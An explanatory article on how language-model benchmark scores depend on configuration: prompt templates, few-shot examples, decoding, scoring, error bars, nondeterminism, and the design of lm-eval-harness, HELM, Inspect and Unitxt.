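# Reproducible benchmark setups for language models: catalogues, evaluation harnesses and configuration drift

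## How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Researchers, customers and governments use the scores to judge what a model can do and to compare models. Readers usually see the result as a single number next to the benchmark's name.

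A benchmark's name does not specify how to word each question, how many solved examples to show beforehand, how to read the model's answer, or what software and hardware to run the model on. These choices make up the configuration of an evaluation, meaning everything about one run apart from the model itself. In 2023 the same model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, scored 63.7 on a multiple-choice benchmark called MMLU under one configuration and 48.8 under another. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different evaluation harnesses, the software that turns benchmark items into prompts, runs a model on them and computes scores. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* also reports that LLaMA-13B, a model a fifth of the size, scored 47.1 with the software that gave LLaMA-65B 63.7, so the change in configuration lowered the score by nearly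 as much as switching to the smaller model.

### One question from data file to percentage

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One question is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The options are (A) through protein transporters called GLUT4, (B) only when insulin is present, (C) through hexokinase, and (D) through a family of acid transporters. The answer key gives A.

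An evaluator first selects the data. Hendrycks and colleagues divided their questions into a development set with five questions per subject, a validation set of 1,540 for tuning settings, and a test set of 14,079 for computing the score. An evaluator who runs only some of the test questions to save money, or who scores the validation set by mistake, will get a different score under the same benchmark name.

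Next the harness puts the question into a prompt, the text that the model receives. A prompt template fixes the wording and layout around each item. The original MMLU template starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about the subject, then gives the question and the lettered options, and ends with "Answer:".

The few-shot examples, solved items that show the model what an answer should look like, go between the opening line and the glucose question. MMLU evaluations normally use the five development questions from the same subject, hence the label "5-shot". EvalScope, a harness in current use, still does this by default. Hugging Face points out that the order of the same five examples can vary between implementations.

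The harness then sends the finished prompt to the model. The model processes it as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an invented example, the token after "Answer:" might be "A" with probability 0.60, "B" with 0.20, "C" and "D" with 0.05 each, and any other token with 0.10. To write longer text, the software picks one token, appends it to the prompt and calls the model again.

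Temperature controls how random that pick is. The model outputs a number z, called a logit, for each token, and at temperature T the probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. At T = 1, the glucose prompt yields "A" 60% of the time. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the odds of "A" against "B" from 3:1 to 9:1. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so by convention that setting means always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

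Under likelihood scoring, the harness compares the probabilities of the answer options and picks the most probable one. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the four letters, which gives "A" for the glucose item. Under generative scoring, the model writes an answer and the harness extracts a letter from it, often by searching for a fixed pattern. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many commercial services hide or restrict token probabilities, so their models can only be scored generatively.

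The metric turns the extracted answer into a number. MMLU uses accuracy, which scores an answer 1 if the letter matches the key and 0 if it does not. The glucose item scores 1, and the harness averages it with the other 14,078 results.

Evaluators can average over all questions (a micro average) or compute an accuracy for each subject and average those (a macro average). If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in one subject and 540 of 900 in another, the micro average is 63% and the macro average 75%. Biderman and colleagues say that the micro average, which the official script uses, is correct for MMLU. They also say that the choice changes results by several percentage points and that publications often omit it.

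Subtracting one of LLaMA-65B's two scores from the other gives a gap of 14.9 percentage points. Hugging Face describes the same gap as a 30% difference, which is its size relative to the lower score.

### How precise the percentage is

A different set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and asks how far the observed average is likely to lie from the average over the whole pool. If a fraction p of answers is correct, a single 0-or-1 result has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error:

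SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of multiple-choice science questions, has only 198 items. For a model that gets 77% of them right, the standard error is sqrt(0.77 × 0.23/198), or about 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 71% to 83%. Many published score differences would fit within that range. When Epoch AI, a research group, ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

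The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but on some benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may lose several points at once. Miller computed a standard error for DROP that accounts for this grouping and got 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple method.

Running the model several times on each question reduces the variance of its score, but not the part that comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four answers per question halve the total variance, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

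Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a fix that takes less compute. On a true/false test with that same even spread, greedy decoding turns every chance of success into 0 or 1. This raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance from sampling one random answer per question. Greedy decoding can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% in a second example.

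Sampling error does not explain why the two LLaMA scores differ. On a test of 14,079 questions, a score of 63.7 has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and both harnesses used the same dataset. A standard error measures the uncertainty within one configuration, not the effect of changing it.

### Three aims that go by the name of reproducibility

Someone reproducing a benchmark result may want identical outputs, the same score within error, or the same conclusion about which model is better. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) made a similar distinction among scientific experiments that reproduce the original outcome, those that reproduce only the analysis and what follows from it, and those that reproduce only the conclusion. Gundersen's middle category does not require equal scores, so it is less strict than the second aim above.

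Identical outputs are the hardest to get. Even greedy decoding, which removes chance from the choice of tokens, can produce different texts from the same prompt. In the main experiment of Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt about Richard Feynman at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was small rounding differences that vary with batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Modified software made all 1,000 texts identical but ran more slowly. In a separate speed test, it took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

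The effect is erratic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt that was run alone and in four kinds of batch, and only the batch of eight produced a different text. For an item like the glucose question, how much this matters depends on the probabilities the model gives the possible answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the numerical variation negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. A model that gives "A" a probability of 0.99 will almost certainly answer "A" on any machine, but if it gives "A" and "B" nearly equal chances, its answer may change from one machine to another.

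Reproducing a score within error is easier than reproducing every answer, because answers that change from right to wrong can be offset by others that change from wrong to right, but they may not cancel out. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a small reasoning model with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

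Most readers of a leaderboard want to know whether one model is better than another. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes reproducing an outcome from reproducing an analysis, using two image classifiers as an example. A repeat experiment reproduces the outcome only if every image gets the same label as before, but it reproduces the analysis as long as the better classifier is again significantly better. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) calls agreement on the interpretation a more general and often less stringent requirement than agreement on outcomes.

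A close ranking can fail to reproduce even when both scores do. If two models each score about 77% on GPQA-Diamond with a standard error of 3 points, and the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is sqrt(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The gap must then exceed about 8 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, but many published gaps are still too small to be significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, comes with a re-analysis of one public leaderboard, which reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

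Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they inferred the structure of a prompt, then repeatedly redrew the set of prompts at random to see whether the ranking held. The last-place model kept its rank in 99% of the redraws. The top two each kept theirs in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Such a ranking is much stronger evidence about which model to avoid than about which to choose.

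### Why there is often no authoritative way to run a benchmark

For many benchmarks, these choices can't be settled by copying the creators' setup, because the benchmarks are older than the practice of prompting. Their creators expected researchers to fine-tune a model (train it further on the benchmark's own training data) and then have it pick from a closed list of labels. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the widely used harness lm-eval-harness, include HellaSwag and ARC among their examples. Both are standard tests for prompted models, but neither came with reference code for testing models that way, so everyone who wanted to use them had to invent a prompt and a way of reading answers.

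Each new user also tends to rewrite the benchmark to fit their own software. Biderman and colleagues compare the process to a "game of telephone", in which details drop out at every retelling. One easily missed detail is that nearly all ARC questions have four options but one has five, and code that assumes four will mishandle it.

Setups can differ even when a benchmark has official code. GPQA-Diamond came with its own evaluation code, but according to Epoch AI, people no longer use it to run the benchmark. Epoch AI compared the versions in four public code libraries and found that they differ in the prompt, the default temperature, and the system message, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text.

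| Library | Prompt asks for step-by-step thinking | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval-harness | Yes | None | 0.0 (for models reached over the internet) |
| OpenAI simple-evals | Yes | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | No | None | 1.0 |
| Groq openbench | No | Short generic instruction | 0.5 |

The variety in setups seems to have had little effect on GPQA-Diamond scores. Epoch AI found that developers' own scores match independent runs, although a real effect of two or three points would be hard to detect with 198 questions.

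MMLU also had official code, written for prompted models from the start. *LLaMA* (2023) used an adapted version of that code and reports a score of 63.4 for the 65B model. Hugging Face got 63.6 with the original code and 63.7 with Stanford's HELM harness. The score of 48.8 came from the January 2023 version of lm-eval-harness, which read the answers differently. Its developers later rewrote their version of MMLU to follow the original, so a score from lm-eval-harness now also depends on the software version.

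## How an evaluation harness specifies and runs a test

LLaMA-65B's lower MMLU score came from lm-eval-harness, open-source software developed by the non-profit research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), the package page for the May 2026 release, lists more than 60 academic benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks and variants. Biderman and colleagues let users decide which benchmarks matter but have firm views on how to run each one, so every benchmark in the harness comes with default settings.

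### A task file, field by field

A benchmark's defaults are in its task definition, normally a short file in YAML, a plain-text format for names and values. The invented example below defines a geography quiz. Its fields follow EleutherAI's *TaskConfig*, which documents version 0.5 of the harness. According to EleutherAI's *Migration Guide*, task files written for version 0.4 still work in version 0.5.

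```yaml
task: my_quiz
dataset_path: my_org/my_quiz
test_split: test
fewshot_split: train
num_fewshot: 2
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nA. {{choices[0]}}\nB. {{choices[1]}}\nC. {{choices[2]}}\nD. {{choices[3]}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_target: "{{['A', 'B', 'C', 'D'][answer]}}"
output_type: generate_until
generation_kwargs:
  until: ["\n"]
  do_sample: false
filter_list:
  - name: first-letter
    filter:
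      - function: regex
        regex_pattern: "([A-D])"
      - function: take_first
metric_list:
  - metric: exact_match
    aggregation: mean
    higher_is_better: true
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

The `dataset_path` field points to a dataset on the Hugging Face Hub, a public website for datasets and models, or to a folder on the user's own machine. Each row of this dataset has a question, four choices and the position of the correct choice, counting from zero. The `doc_to_text` field is the prompt template. The harness replaces each expression in double braces with the matching part of the row, and `\n` starts a new line. A row about the capital of France becomes:

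```
Question: Which city is the capital of France?
A. Lyon
B. Marseille
C. Paris
D. Nice
Answer:
```

The correct position for this row is 2, which `doc_to_target` converts to "C". The harness builds the two few-shot examples from the `train` split with the same template, adds a space and the correct letter to each, and separates them with a blank line. Because the harness adds the space, EleutherAI's *Your First Task* warns against ending templates with one.

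The remaining fields control how the model's answer is generated and scored. `output_type` selects free generation, `until` stops the text at the first line break, and `do_sample: false` sets greedy decoding. The filter extracts a letter from the text, `exact_match` compares it with the target, and `mean` averages the results over all questions.

When an author omits a field, the harness applies a default, and some defaults affect the score. The table lists the defaults from EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* and related documentation pages.

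| Omitted setting | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Test split | Evaluates the validation split |
| Number of few-shot examples | Uses the number on the command line, or no examples |
| Way of choosing examples | Draws them at random |
| Output type | Lets the model generate text |
| Generation settings | Decodes greedily |
| Stop text | Stops at the separator between few-shot examples, normally a blank line |
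| Filter | Scores the raw response |
| Rule for combining repeated answers | Scores only the first answer |

The documentation is contradictory about what happens when a generation task doesn't specify a metric. According to *Your First Task*, the harness applies exact match automatically, but according to EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics*, there is no default, so it is safer for a task's author to name the metric.

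A task file may not contain the whole definition. Repeating the same template for each of MMLU's 57 subjects would invite mistakes, so a file can inherit from another. EleutherAI's example for MMLU's anatomy questions has three lines, which give the names of a shared template file, the task and the data subset. Files can also call Python functions to clean the data, write the prompt or compute the metric. Someone who wants to know the exact input a model received may therefore have to read a YAML file, its parent file and some Python code.

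The last field, `version`, is a number the author updates by hand. EleutherAI asks authors to raise it after any breaking change and to describe the change in the task's notes. If an author forgets to raise it, two different definitions will have the same version number.

### From a question to a request

The harness turns each row into one or more requests to the model. It sends them through a backend, the code that connects the harness to an inference engine (software that runs a model from its weights, such as vLLM) or to a provider's service. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* describes four output types, which differ in what the harness requests and what it receives.

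The `multiple_choice` type uses likelihood scoring. For the France question, the harness sends four requests, one per option, and the backend returns the logarithm of each option's probability. Suppose the values are −2.3 for "A", −3.0 for "B", −0.3 for "C" and −3.0 for "D", or probabilities of about 10%, 5%, 74% and 5%. "C" has the highest probability, so the item scores 1.

The author also decides whether the options are the letters, as above, or the names of the cities. If they are the names, the prompt usually leaves out the lettered list, and the harness compares how probable "Lyon", "Marseille", "Paris" and "Nice" are as continuations of the question. Evaluators call this a cloze format. It tests the same fact but doesn't require the model to match an answer to a letter.

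The `loglikelihood` type scores a single continuation. According to EleutherAI's *Metrics*, accuracy is 1 only if greedy decoding would have produced that continuation. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", a model assigns probability 0.40 to "Paris" and 0.45 to "the". The item scores 0, although the model would have picked Paris from a list of four cities.

With `loglikelihood_rolling`, the harness measures the probability the model assigns to an entire text, such as an encyclopedia article, rather than to an answer to a question. It reports the result as perplexity. If the average log-probability per token is −2, the perplexity per token is e², or about 7.4, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Texts longer than the model can process at once have to be split. Biderman and colleagues warn that the usual method, splitting them into non-overlapping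 windows, favours models that can process longer windows.

The quiz file uses `generate_until`, which has the model write until it produces a stop string. This is the only output type that works with OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat services, because the harness cannot get token probabilities from them. A benchmark defined as `multiple_choice` therefore needs a second, generative definition to run on those services, and the two definitions measure somewhat different things.

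Some assumptions in older task files do not hold for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For example, a stop text such as the quiz's line break can cut a model off before it finishes reasoning. In *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, the release notes for version 0.4.12, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) report that the harness no longer passes a task's stop texts to vLLM for such models. The same release does not allow likelihood scoring with a model's thinking mode on. It also requires users who turn the mode on to specify the marker that ends the reasoning, so the harness can separate the reasoning from the answer. Earlier versions accepted these faulty combinations and failed without an error message.

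### From a response to a score

The harness passes each response through the filters before it computes a metric. The quiz's filter looks for the first capital letter from A to D. If the correct answer is C and the model writes "Certainly! The answer is B", the filter returns the "C" from "Certainly", and the harness marks the wrong answer as correct. EleutherAI advises users of closed chat models to read a few outputs first to check that extraction works.

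A harness can apply several filters to the same set of responses. In an example from EleutherAI's *Filters*, a model writes 64 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The harness then computes three scores: one from the first solution, one from the most common answer among the first eight, and one from the most common answer among all 64. All three appear in the results under the name GSM8K, so anyone publishing a score needs to name the filter as well.

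After filtering, the harness scores each response, combines repeated responses to the same question, and aggregates over questions. If an author requests 64 repeats but sets neither a voting filter nor a combining rule, the harness generates 64 answers and scores only one, which wastes a lot of computation. Setting the rule to `mean` would average all 64 scores, and `pass_at_k` would estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

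The harness also prints a standard error by default. It estimates this by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the questions at random many times and measuring how much the score varies.

### What the run leaves behind, and what the command line changes

According to the source code in EleutherAI's *Entry Points*, the harness's results include the model's name and loading arguments, the batch size, the device, any limit on the number of questions, the generation settings from the command line and four random seeds. The harness also records the date, an identifier for the code version, a description of the computing environment and details of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It can store the task configuration alongside the scores.

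Logged samples are the more useful record for finding errors. They contain each item with the model's input and output, so someone else can see the "Certainly" mistake, fix the filter and rescore the answers without running the model again. Whether the harness saves them by default depends on how the user starts it. EleutherAI's *Configuration Files* lists sample logging as off, but the equivalent Python function has it on.

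Users can change much of a task from the command line without touching its file or its name. These are the main options in EleutherAI's *CLI Reference*:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--num_fewshot` | Replaces the number of few-shot examples |
| `--gen_kwargs` | Replaces generation settings such as temperature |
| `--apply_chat_template` | Wraps the prompt in the model's chat template |
| `--system_instruction` | Adds a system message |
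| `--limit` | Runs only some of the questions |
| `--include_path` | Loads the user's own task files |
| `@format` after the task name | Replaces the template, output type and scoring (version 0.5) |

Most of these options leave a trace in the results file, but a reader who sees only "MMLU, lm-eval-harness" in a paper can't tell whether they were used. The `--include_path` option can change the most, because it lets a user's own file replace a built-in task of the same name. The number of few-shot examples in the results table can also differ from the number in the prompt, because a task author can change the displayed number through a separate metadata field.

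Some options have less effect than users may expect. Generation settings have no effect on tasks with likelihood scoring. For generation tasks, a user who raises the temperature without turning on sampling may still get greedy decoding, and the harness prints a reminder to turn sampling on. According to a comment in the code, `--num_fewshot` does not apply to tasks that set the number of few-shot examples to zero.

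The chat template, the set of markers that separates system, user and assistant text, is off by default. That suits base models, which are not trained on conversation, but chat models normally receive their input with these markers. The harness prints a warning if the template is off and the model's loading arguments contain "inst" or "chat". Google's instruction-tuned gemma-4-31B-it would not trigger the warning because its name contains neither. EleutherAI's package page gives an example command that runs this model without the template.

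The harness logs the chat template and the system message by passing them to a separate tracking object. Someone who calls the Python function directly has to supply that object, or this part of the code logs neither.

### Who decides the defaults

For most users the defaults are the benchmark, since few people rewrite a task before running it. Biderman and colleagues choose them in this order:

1. If the people who train language models broadly agree on a procedure, use it.
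2. Otherwise, use the official implementation, if it is clear and unambiguous.
3. Otherwise, use whatever the people who evaluate models broadly agree on.
4. If several versions are common and none has broad support, pick one of them, preferably one from a paper that introduced a model.

EleutherAI calls these guidelines rather than rules and allows exceptions. Biderman and colleagues give four reasons why the order puts model developers' practices above the benchmark creators' own code. They have found developers harder to persuade than evaluators, so a standard that developers ignore is unlikely to spread. Many developers don't release the models they report on, so others can make comparable measurements only by copying the developers' procedure. Developers also see new models first and tend to notice sooner which ways of testing them work. Finally, many users will follow the developers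 whatever the harness does.

According to the package page, another reason EleutherAI matches common practice is to reduce the damage when people compare scores across papers, which it discourages but expects them to do anyway.

The policy does help with that problem, as ARC shows. Biderman and colleagues tested this set of school science questions without few-shot examples in two formats, cloze and the lettered format used in MMLU. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with cloze and 81.3% with letters. Only the lettered format gave results consistent with Mistral's published score. A harness that used only cloze would have made any new model look about 25 points worse against that published score than it should.

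In the same experiment, GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model from EleutherAI, scored 38.0% with cloze and 26.6% with letters, which is close to guessing among four options. Biderman and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's failure to follow the lettered format. They say that if this format had been standard earlier, they might have concluded that their training data was worthless and wasted a lot of work and computing time looking for a fault that wasn't there. A default taken from the developers of recent models suits those models, but it can make an older or differently trained model appear to know less than it does.

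The first rule, to follow agreement among developers, is also hard to apply when developers don't publish the formats they use. Biderman and colleagues found no documentation of the format that Mistral and Meta used for ARC, so they inferred it by trying formats until the scores matched.

Companies use benchmark scores as advertising, and Biderman and colleagues describe strong pressure on them to pick flattering tasks and prompts. A harness that copies the developers' procedure can also copy that bias and apply it to every model tested, while appearing neutral. Copying the procedure works well for checking a new model against published scores, but it gives weaker grounds for believing that the default is the best way to measure what a model knows. For that purpose, it makes sense to run a second format and report both results.

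People also tune models to widely used defaults. Hugging Face ran its Open LLM Leaderboard on lm-eval-harness, and Biderman and colleagues saw people fine-tune models to fit the leaderboard's format, including the separators used in particular versions of the harness. This could raise a model's rank without adding to its knowledge.

### Two other designs: HELM and Inspect

Stanford's HELM leaves fewer decisions to the user. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues introduced it in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). They chose 16 core scenarios, each combining a task with a kind of text, and seven categories of metric, including accuracy, robustness and fairness. They ran 30 models under the same conditions and published the raw prompts and outputs.

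If the outputs are published, anyone can read and rescore a model's answers even after the company withdraws the model and nobody can run it again. Shared code alone does not allow this. Giving every model the same prompts does not guarantee an equally fair test, because a format that suits one model can greatly reduce another's score, as the ARC results illustrate.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its harness, Inspect, around three parts. A dataset holds the items, a solver produces the answers, and a scorer grades them. For the geography quiz, the solver could just send each question to the model. It could also be an agent's scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a working loop, without any change to the dataset or scorer. Inspect therefore suits tests in which a model takes many steps better than a prompt template does.

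Scoring in Inspect can happen separately from the run. UK AISI's documentation describes commands that postpone scoring, rescore an existing log and edit individual scores. A scorer can call another model to grade open-ended answers, or examine the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) in which an agent worked. A report therefore has to state the version and instructions of any grading model, which are part of the configuration, and note any edits to the logged scores.

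Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made evaluations for this harness, many of them from outside contributors. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe eight months of maintaining more than 70 of them. They conclude that ordinary software practice is not enough, and their remedies include organising contributors into cohorts, systematically checking quality for reproducibility, and using statistical methods to decide how often to repeat a test.

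The bugs that EleutherAI's contributors fixed in version 0.4.12 show why such checks matter. In GPQA, a clean-up step deleted bracketed text, which corrupted some answers, including mathematical expressions. In RACE, a reading test, the template dropped the body of the question. In MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the answers to the few-shot examples appeared in the user's part of the conversation when the chat template was on.

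Errors like these may not stop a run. The harness has a command that checks a task's file syntax, access to the data and whether the template produces text before the task is used, but a template that has lost its question can still pass. Everyone who runs the faulty task gets the same fault, so their scores may agree closely and still be wrong. Comparing a new implementation with published results can catch some of these errors, as can reading the finished prompts.

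### What a harness, task and version pin down

Biderman and colleagues report that naming the lm-eval-harness task and code version has become a de facto standard for papers. If the task is unmodified, readers can use this information to look up the prompt template, the source of the few-shot examples, the request type, the filters, the metric and the method of averaging in the code for that release.

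Identifying a test setup takes the harness version as well as the task's own version number. Release 0.4.12 also corrected the harness's shared median function, which had been returning an arbitrary value instead of the median. The fix could change the score of any task that used the function, even if the task's file had not changed.

Neither number identifies the data completely. A task file names a dataset on the Hub, but unless the task's author specifies a revision, the harness loads whatever version the dataset's owner currently provides. The numbers also leave out the user's command-line settings and how the model was run. EleutherAI treats Hugging Face's software as the reference, notes that vLLM's output occasionally differs from it, and provides a script for comparing the two.

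A paper can close most of these gaps by publishing the full command, any custom task files, the dataset revision, the results file and the logged samples. The samples are the most direct evidence because they show the prompt the model received and the answer the harness scored.

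## How Unitxt builds evaluations from a shared catalogue

Unitxt, an open-source Python library from IBM Research, stores a benchmark's data, prompt and metric as separate parts in a shared catalogue, whereas lm-eval-harness keeps them together in one task file. In *Unitxt*, Bandel, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) say that researchers often rewrite the code that prepares data for a language model, which leads to mismatched scores and hidden bugs. Unitxt users instead combine parts from the catalogue into an evaluation, and can try a new system prompt in an existing evaluation without changing the rest.

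### The parts of an evaluation

A recipe is the complete specification of one evaluation. It combines these parts:

| Part | What it takes in | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The location of a dataset or metric | Raw data, or a metric |
| Data-task card | Raw data | Rows with the fields that the task requires |
| Task | Rows from the card | The same fields, with the metrics to apply |
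| Template | The fields of a row; later, the model's reply | The question and expected answer as text; later, the reply in the form the metric needs |
| System prompt | Nothing | A standing instruction to the model |
| Format | The template's text, the system prompt and any few-shot examples | The finished prompt |
| Extension | The output of any data-preparation step | An altered version of it |

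A task is an abstract definition, such as "translation", that several datasets can share. One dataset can serve several tasks. Unitxt's *Datasets* documentation page gives the example of question-and-answer pairs, which can test either answering questions or writing them. The card connects a particular dataset to a particular task. In the page's translation example, the card copies the English sentence into a field called `text` and the German one into `translation`, then adds two fields that name the languages.

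The card can therefore affect the wording of the prompt, although the template mainly determines it. The example card misspells the target language, *Deutsch*, as "deutch", and a template that asks for a translation into the target language would copy the mistake into every prompt.

Extensions are mostly useful for testing robustness. They can add stray spaces, introduce spelling mistakes or swap words for synonyms. They can also replace the answers in the few-shot examples with random ones, which helps show how much a model relies on those answers.

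### From a recipe to a prompt

STS-B is a benchmark of sentence pairs. The model rates how similar the two sentences are, and the score depends on how well its ratings agree with people's. Bandel and colleagues specify an evaluation on it with this recipe:

```
card=cards.stsb,
template=templates.text_similarity,
sys_prompt=prompts.helpful,
format=formats.user_agent,
num_demos=1
```

The card loads the data and puts each pair into the task's standard fields: `sentence1`, `sentence2` and `label`, the human rating. The template turns these fields into text. The last line requests one few-shot example. In the paper's illustration, the prompt contains the following text, in this order:

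| Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| you are helpful model | System prompt |
| for the following texts rank the similarity between 1 to 5. | Template |
| Text 1: "i love ice cream" Text 2: "i like ice cream" | Few-shot example, laid out by the template |
| 4.8 | Human rating of the few-shot example |
| Text 1: "i hate pizza" Text 2: "i like pizza" | Item being tested, laid out by the template |

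The format puts markers around the system prompt and at the start of each user and model turn. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model should continue with a rating for the pizza sentences.

### From a reply to a correlation

The template also converts the model's reply back into data. A general clean-up first keeps only the first non-empty line, removes surrounding spaces and changes capitals to lower case. A second step converts the result to the type the task needs, which for STS-B is a number. Bandel and colleagues note that a model might write "2.43" or "two and a half", depending on the template and the few-shot examples, and that both should become numbers before scoring.

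These rules can lose a correct answer. If a model writes "Here is my rating:" and puts the number on the next line, the clean-up discards the number.

The metric for STS-B is Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the model's ratings with the order of the human ones. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and there are n pairs without ties, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

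Here is an invented example with five pairs:

| Pair | Human rating | Model's rating | Human rank | Model's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only the order counts, so a model that rated every pair one point too low would get the same score.

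Now suppose the model wrote its rating for pair A as "four and a half" and the conversion step turned any words into 0. Pair A would drop to last place, the squared differences would add up to 22, and the correlation would fall to −0.1. One such reply among thousands of pairs would change the correlation much less, but a model that often writes numbers as words would still score much lower.

Unitxt can report a confidence interval with the score, which it estimates by bootstrapping.

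### How the catalogue stores and shares entries

Each catalogue entry is a JSON file, and the entry's name gives the file's location. For example, `cards.stsb` is the file `stsb.json` in the folder `cards`. Unitxt can read entries from folders on the user's machine or from the community catalogue on GitHub. The GitHub address contains the installed Unitxt version number, so the user gets the entries as they stood at that release.

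A user adds an entry by calling `add_to_catalog` with the new part and a name. By default, Unitxt saves the entry as a file in the library's own folder. An organisation can choose another folder for a private catalogue and register it with a function call or an environment variable. It can then combine its confidential data and prompts with public templates. A user can share a card by sending a colleague the file to paste into a local catalogue, or by proposing it for the official release.

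The documentation recommends running `test_card` first. It tries the card with each of its templates, prints three examples, and applies the metrics to random text and to the correct answers. Most metrics should score near 0 on the random text and 1 on the correct answers. The test can reveal a metric that reads the wrong field, but not a confusing instruction, because it doesn't run a model.

### Running recipes in other harnesses

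In the original connection to lm-eval-harness, the task file gives `unitxt/data` as the dataset and puts the recipe where the name of a data subset normally goes. The harness receives rows that contain finished prompts. Bandel and colleagues needed no code changes for the data and about 30 lines to make Unitxt's metrics available. The connection added kinds of task that the harness lacked, such as finding the names of people and places in a text.

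The Unitxt integration in LM Evaluation Harness did not carry over all of the catalogue's flexibility. The harness's earlier instructions describe a script that generated task files with one default template for each kind of task. EleutherAI's current documentation also shows a task file that contains a recipe and a reference to a Python class, so the person writing the file can choose the template directly.

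Stanford's HELM added support for Unitxt recipes in September 2024. Mai, Bandel and colleagues (2024) describe how users pass a recipe to HELM on the command line in *Advancing Customizable Benchmarking in HELM via Unitxt Integration*. Their example runs GPT-2 on ten items from WNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The integration more than doubled the number of datasets available in HELM and added structured data such as tables, which HELM's text scenarios had mostly lacked.

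Mai and colleagues say that people who share a recipe can reproduce the same prompts in different frameworks. The tests can still differ, because the harness controls how the model generates its answer. In the paper's example for lm-eval-harness, the text that stops generation is set in the harness's task file, not in the recipe. If HELM used different stop text, it could cut off the same answer at a different point. The recipe in that example also adds markers for user and model turns, so a user who turned on the harness's chat template would wrap a second set of markers around the first.

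Changes in other software can break a connection too. Bandel and colleagues advertised that Unitxt worked without installation because Hugging Face's `datasets` library downloaded and ran its code. According to *Cannot load Conll2003*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the library stopped supporting such code in version 4.0.0, and users who need it must use version 3.6.0 or earlier. The instructions in LM Evaluation Harness's *Unitxt* require users to install Unitxt first.

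### Separate parts or one task file

Separate parts make it easier to test the effect of a single choice. Mai and colleagues give the example of changing a system prompt while keeping the instructions and few-shot examples constant. A user of lm-eval-harness can run the same experiment, but the experiment is easier to check in Unitxt because the two recipes differ in one name.

A single Unitxt template includes both the wording of the question and the rules for processing the reply, so swapping templates can change both. To measure the effect of wording alone, a researcher has to check that the two templates process replies by the same rules.

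Sharing parts also means that each correction or mistake affects more evaluations. When Unitxt's maintainers introduced a new multiple-choice template in version 1.4.0, the change affected all the catalogue's question-answering datasets. In lm-eval-harness, an edit to one task file affects only that task and any that inherit from it.

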